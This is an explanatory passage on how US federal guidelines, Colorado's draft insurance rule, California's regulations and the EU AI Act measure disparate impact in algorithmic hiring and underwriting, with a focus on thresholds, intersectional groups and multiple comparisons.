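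### Small groups and combined groups

The guidelines also contain a 2% provision, similar to the exclusion in New York's audits. When hiring, an employer has to calculate a ratio for any group that makes up at least 2% of the local labour force or more than 2% of the applicants, whereas New York's exclusion depends only on a group's share of the audit data. Under the federal provision, an employer can't drop a group just because few of its members applied, which matters if the employer discouraged them from applying. The employer also has to keep records on groups below 2%.

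The US selection guidelines do not require employers to compare intersectional groups such as Black women. The agencies reasoned that a neutral and objective procedure with no adverse impact by race or sex is "unlikely to have an impact against a subgroup", but added that the apparent exclusion of a subgroup may still suggest discrimination.

That reasoning fails for the classifier that approves only Black men and White women, but it can also fail in a much more ordinary case. Imagine four equally large groups with these selection rates:

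| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| **White** | 60% | 51% |
| **Black** | 51% | 43% |

The impact ratio is 0.85 for women and 0.85 for Black applicants, so the tool passes the rule on both. Black women, however, have a ratio of 0.72 compared with White men. Their lower ratio reflects the two moderate disadvantages combined, with no additional disadvantage specific to Black women. The agencies' method does not detect this because it examines sex and race separately.

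Leaving these groups out reduces false findings. The agencies shortened the list of comparisons by assuming that the omitted ones would rarely matter. Employers could have tested that assumption with the records they already had to keep.

Under the EEOC regulations, the guidelines also do not apply to discrimination by age or disability, so they would not have determined which age groups to compare in the Pittsburgh layoffs.

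### The case that everything has a disparate impact

The law professor Gail Heriot makes the best-known argument against this approach in *Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Makes Almost Everything Presumptively Illegal* (2020). She argues that nearly every job criterion disadvantages some group defined by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. If a disparity is enough to make a criterion suspect, almost all of them are, and officials can choose which employers to pursue.

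Her argument holds even without chance variation, because people from different countries and religions differ on average in schooling, age, work experience and where they live, so their true selection rates will differ too. Suppose the true rates average 50% and have a standard deviation of five percentage points across groups. The lowest impact ratio will typically be about 0.79 with five groups and about 0.63 with 50, which is not many groups for national origin and religion together. A correction for multiple comparisons would not remove these gaps, and more data would confirm them.

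The Justice Department took up this argument in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an Office of Legal Counsel opinion for the EEOC that cites Heriot repeatedly. The department added that White people and men have the same right to bring these claims as anyone else. On that view, any gap between two groups disadvantages a group that could sue.

The Office of Legal Counsel is most concerned about how employers respond. New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because White candidates had done better and the city feared a lawsuit. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that discarding the results was discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have been liable for using them. If every selection method produces a disparity somewhere, an employer's safest course may be to adjust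 its decisions until the numbers look balanced, and the Office of Legal Counsel calls the pressure to do so unconstitutional.

Defending a criterion can also be expensive. Under the guidelines, an employer whose process has an adverse impact generally has to validate it, for instance by showing that test scores predict job performance. The opinion counts 34 "essential" items of documentation for such a study. A small employer could also have too few people to prove that a useful test works. If a test has a correlation of 0.2 with performance, an employer needs about 194 people with both test scores and performance ratings for an 80% chance of a significant result. With 50 people, the chance is 28%. However, the guidelines allow other kinds of evidence and let employers borrow or share studies.

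### What a disparity is supposed to start

Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC from 2021 to 2025, rejects the Justice Department's reading. Burrows points out in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that the law forbids only *unjustified* disparate impact. An employer may keep a requirement that is truly related to the job if no less discriminatory alternative exists.

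Burrows gives the example of a trucking company that rejected women because they failed a test. The company had no evidence that the test measured anything the job required, and many of the women had already done the work successfully. The case depended on whether the test had anything to do with driving trucks, which a statistical gap alone could not have shown. Burrows argues that the same question is useful for AI tools because it gives employers a reason to check that a product predicts job performance before they rely on it.

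SIOP (2025), the professional society for industrial psychologists, defends the guidelines on similar grounds in a policy brief. It warns that without a common standard for validating tests, "merit" can mean whatever an individual manager believes it means.

Burrows has the stronger legal argument. Heriot's premise is probably true, but it does not make nearly every criterion illegal, because a disparity is only the first of three steps. The sceptics are more convincing about cost. If almost every employer fails the first step, it does little to distinguish between them, and the outcome depends on the other two. Those steps can be slow and expensive, and an employer may settle or abandon a good test to avoid them.

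The Office of Legal Counsel responds by making the later steps much easier for employers. It would presume that background checks, aptitude tests and similar requirements are related to the job. To justify a practice, an employer would need to show only that it is a rational or helpful way to serve a valid purpose. A worker would then have to prove that some alternative with less disparate impact is equally effective, including in cost.

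This would protect employers from true findings as well as false ones. Suppose a tool rejects Black applicants at twice the rate of White applicants, the gap persists in fresh data, and the tool predicts performance only slightly better than chance. An employer might still call the tool helpful. A stricter first step would address weak statistics more directly, for example by requiring a minimum gap and a correction for the number of groups searched.

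### What an agency can withdraw

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to end the use of disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). That September, the Associated Press reported that the EEOC would close pending complaints based only on disparate impact.

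The Office of Legal Counsel issued its opinion on 9 June 2026. The Office of Personnel Management, which sets rules for federal hiring, says it then removed references to the guidelines from its regulations. On 16 October, the EEOC and the Justice Department each sent a rescission of the guidelines to the White House. Both were still under review about a week later, according to the government's *Executive Order Review Search Results* (2026). The National Law Review reports that the EEOC's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027.

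The rescission doesn't cover the guidelines' record-keeping requirements, which the EEOC is handling in a separate proposal. In June 2026, two weeks after the legal opinion, the White House's regulatory office renewed its approval of those requirements until June 2029, according to DirectEmployers (2026), an association of employers. Employers could therefore still have to keep the data for calculating impact ratios after the four-fifths rule is gone. The Labor Department also has its own copy of the guidelines, which the EEOC can't withdraw.

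An agency also cannot repeal a statute, and Congress wrote disparate impact, including the three steps, into Title VII in 1991. Congress never wrote it into Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers organisations that receive federal funds, so the Justice Department could remove it there in December 2025 by rescinding parts of its own regulations.

The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion binds only the EEOC and is not a court ruling or a new law, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Private lawsuits and state-law claims can continue, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). Crowell & Moring expect employers to repeat the opinion's arguments in court, so judges may still narrow the law. The opinion does not address age claims, which come under a different statute.

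Title VII requires a worker to show that a practice "causes a disparate impact", but Congress did not specify how large or how certain the impact must be. Without the guidelines, federal employment law would have no written threshold, and courts would have only their own significance tests. An employer with results like the pooled pymetrics figures, where the ratio is above 0.8 but the gap is far larger than chance would explain, would then lose a useful, though never decisive, argument.

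### Colorado's tests for life insurers

Colorado tried to write a more exact rule. A 2021 state law bars insurers from using outside consumer data, algorithms or predictive models in ways that unfairly discriminate. In September 2023, the state's Division of Insurance published a draft regulation that would require life insurers to test for such discrimination. A separate rule on governance and risk management has since taken effect, but the testing rule was still a draft in 2025.

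Under the draft, an insurer first estimates each applicant's race or ethnicity from their first name, surname and address. It then compares Black, Hispanic, and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants with White applicants on two results:

- **Approvals:** The insurer looks for a statistically significant difference in approval rates of at least five percentage points.
- **Premiums:** The insurer looks for a statistically significant difference of at least 5% in the price per $1,000 of cover.

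The insurer may adjust for a short list of factors, such as age, sex, tobacco use and policy type. If a gap meets both conditions, the insurer has to run further tests on the outside data it used, to find which variables contributed to the gap. If those tests show unfair discrimination, the insurer has to correct it.

Like the two-part test in the pymetrics study, the draft requires a gap to be both statistically significant and large, with a minimum of five points. Suppose an insurer approves 80% of applicants and has a very large number of White applicants to compare with. For a group of 100, a gap is significant only if it reaches about eight points. For a group of 1,000, 2.5 points is enough, so the five-point minimum is the stricter condition. The two conditions are equally strict for a group of about 250.

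The draft also fixes White applicants as the comparison group in advance, whereas in New York luck decides which group sets the standard. But a five-point gap is a larger relative difference when approval rates are low. If an insurer approves 90% of White applicants and 85% of Black applicants, the draft rule flags the gap, but the four-fifths rule does not, because the ratio of 0.94 is well above 0.8. The two rules set the same threshold when the White approval rate is 25%, and below that the four-fifths rule is stricter.

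A group can be flagged even when its true gap is less than five points. In a group of 1,000 with an approval rate of about 80%, a true gap of four points would appear as five or more about a fifth of the time. Tang and colleagues' method would make such flags much rarer.

Estimating race from names and addresses could hide some disparities. If only 75% of the people the method labels Black are Black, and the rest have the same approval rate as White applicants, a true gap of six points will appear as 4.5 points and won't trigger further testing. But estimation lets the insurer include applicants who never stated their race, whom New York's auditors have to leave out.

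### What the Colorado draft leaves open

An insurer that tests three groups on two results makes only six comparisons, so it hardly needs to correct for multiple comparisons. In a fair system, each comparison has at most about a 2.5% chance of producing a significant gap to the group's disadvantage, so the chance of any false flag is at most about 15%. The five-point minimum gap makes that chance far lower for large groups. In a group of 1,000 people with an approval rate of 80%, chance alone would produce a five-point shortfall about once in 25,000 tests.

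The draft keeps its list of groups short by testing only race and ethnicity, with no intersectional groups, although the 2021 law also covers religion, sex, disability, sexual orientation and gender identity. If Colorado extended the same tests to 50 groups, many would be small, and the minimum gap would do little to screen out chance differences. With 100 comparisons, a fair insurer could expect up to 2.5 false flags, and the draft has no rule for adjusting the significance level.

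The multiple comparisons problem also arises in the follow-up tests. Suppose an insurer uses 40 outside variables and tests each one for three groups, for a total of 120 tests. If none of the variables contributed to the gap, testing at a significance level of 0.05 would still produce six false findings on average. The insurer might remove a harmless variable and leave the real cause in place.

These tests look for the cause of a gap, usually in the data that revealed it, so they can't confirm that the gap would appear again. An insurer could first repeat the flagged comparison on new applicants and then look for the cause.

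### California and the European Union

California relies on evidence about testing instead of a numerical threshold. Its civil rights regulator's rules on automated hiring systems, which took effect in October 2025, confirm that state discrimination law covers these systems and require employers to keep relevant records for four years. A court may also consider whether an employer tested for bias, how recent and thorough the testing was, and how the employer responded to the results. According to PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026), state lawmakers are considering further requirements for testing and transparency.

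An employer can therefore strengthen its defence with a good audit, but the rules do not define what makes an audit good. An audit of two groups and an audit of 200 could both count. A court would have to decide whether the smaller audit was too narrow, or whether a disparity in the larger one appeared because so many groups were tested. California's employment regulations have long adopted the federal guidelines by reference, so the four-fifths rule may survive there after the federal agencies withdraw it.

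The European Union's AI Act treats hiring software as high-risk. Under Article 10, a provider must examine its training, validation and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. These duties were due to apply to hiring software from August 2026, but an amendment that July postponed them to December 2027.

Article 10 doesn't specify which groups to compare, a minimum gap or a significance level. A provider could reasonably claim to be looking for bias whether it compared men with women or checked the thousands of intersectional groups that Himmelreich and colleagues counted for a European audit.

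European discrimination law gives some guidance on disparities that arise by chance. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the EU's Court of Justice considered a British rule that protected employees from unfair dismissal only after two years in the job. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met that condition. The court did not think this gap was large enough on its face to suggest discrimination, but said a smaller gap could if it persisted over a long period. It told national courts to consider whether the figures covered enough people and whether they reflected "purely fortuitous or short-term phenomena".

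Requiring a gap to persist is a rough form of retesting, and it works better than a single significance test when an auditor has searched many groups. It would not fully solve the problem, since consecutive years may include many of the same workers. It also takes time, which is hard to justify if a new tool is rejecting thousands of applicants a month.

### Multiple comparisons in the rules and standards

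None of the federal guidelines, Colorado's draft, California's rules or the AI Act specifies how an auditor should adjust for the number of groups. Technical standards have not provided a rule either. ISO/IEC TR 24027 (2021), an international report on bias in AI systems, describes fairness measures an auditor might use, but a technical report cannot impose requirements. European standards bodies have been drafting a standard on managing bias to support the AI Act, and that standard would be a natural place for a rule on multiple comparisons.

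The American guidelines do contain such a rule, but it applies to validating tests. In Section 14, the agencies warn employers about "capitalization on chance". An employer that tries many tests and relies on the few that seem to predict performance will probably overestimate how well they work. The agencies recommend using a large sample and cross-validation, which means checking the result on people who were not in the original analysis. They never extended that advice to employers or investigators who compare many groups and focus on the few with the lowest ratios.
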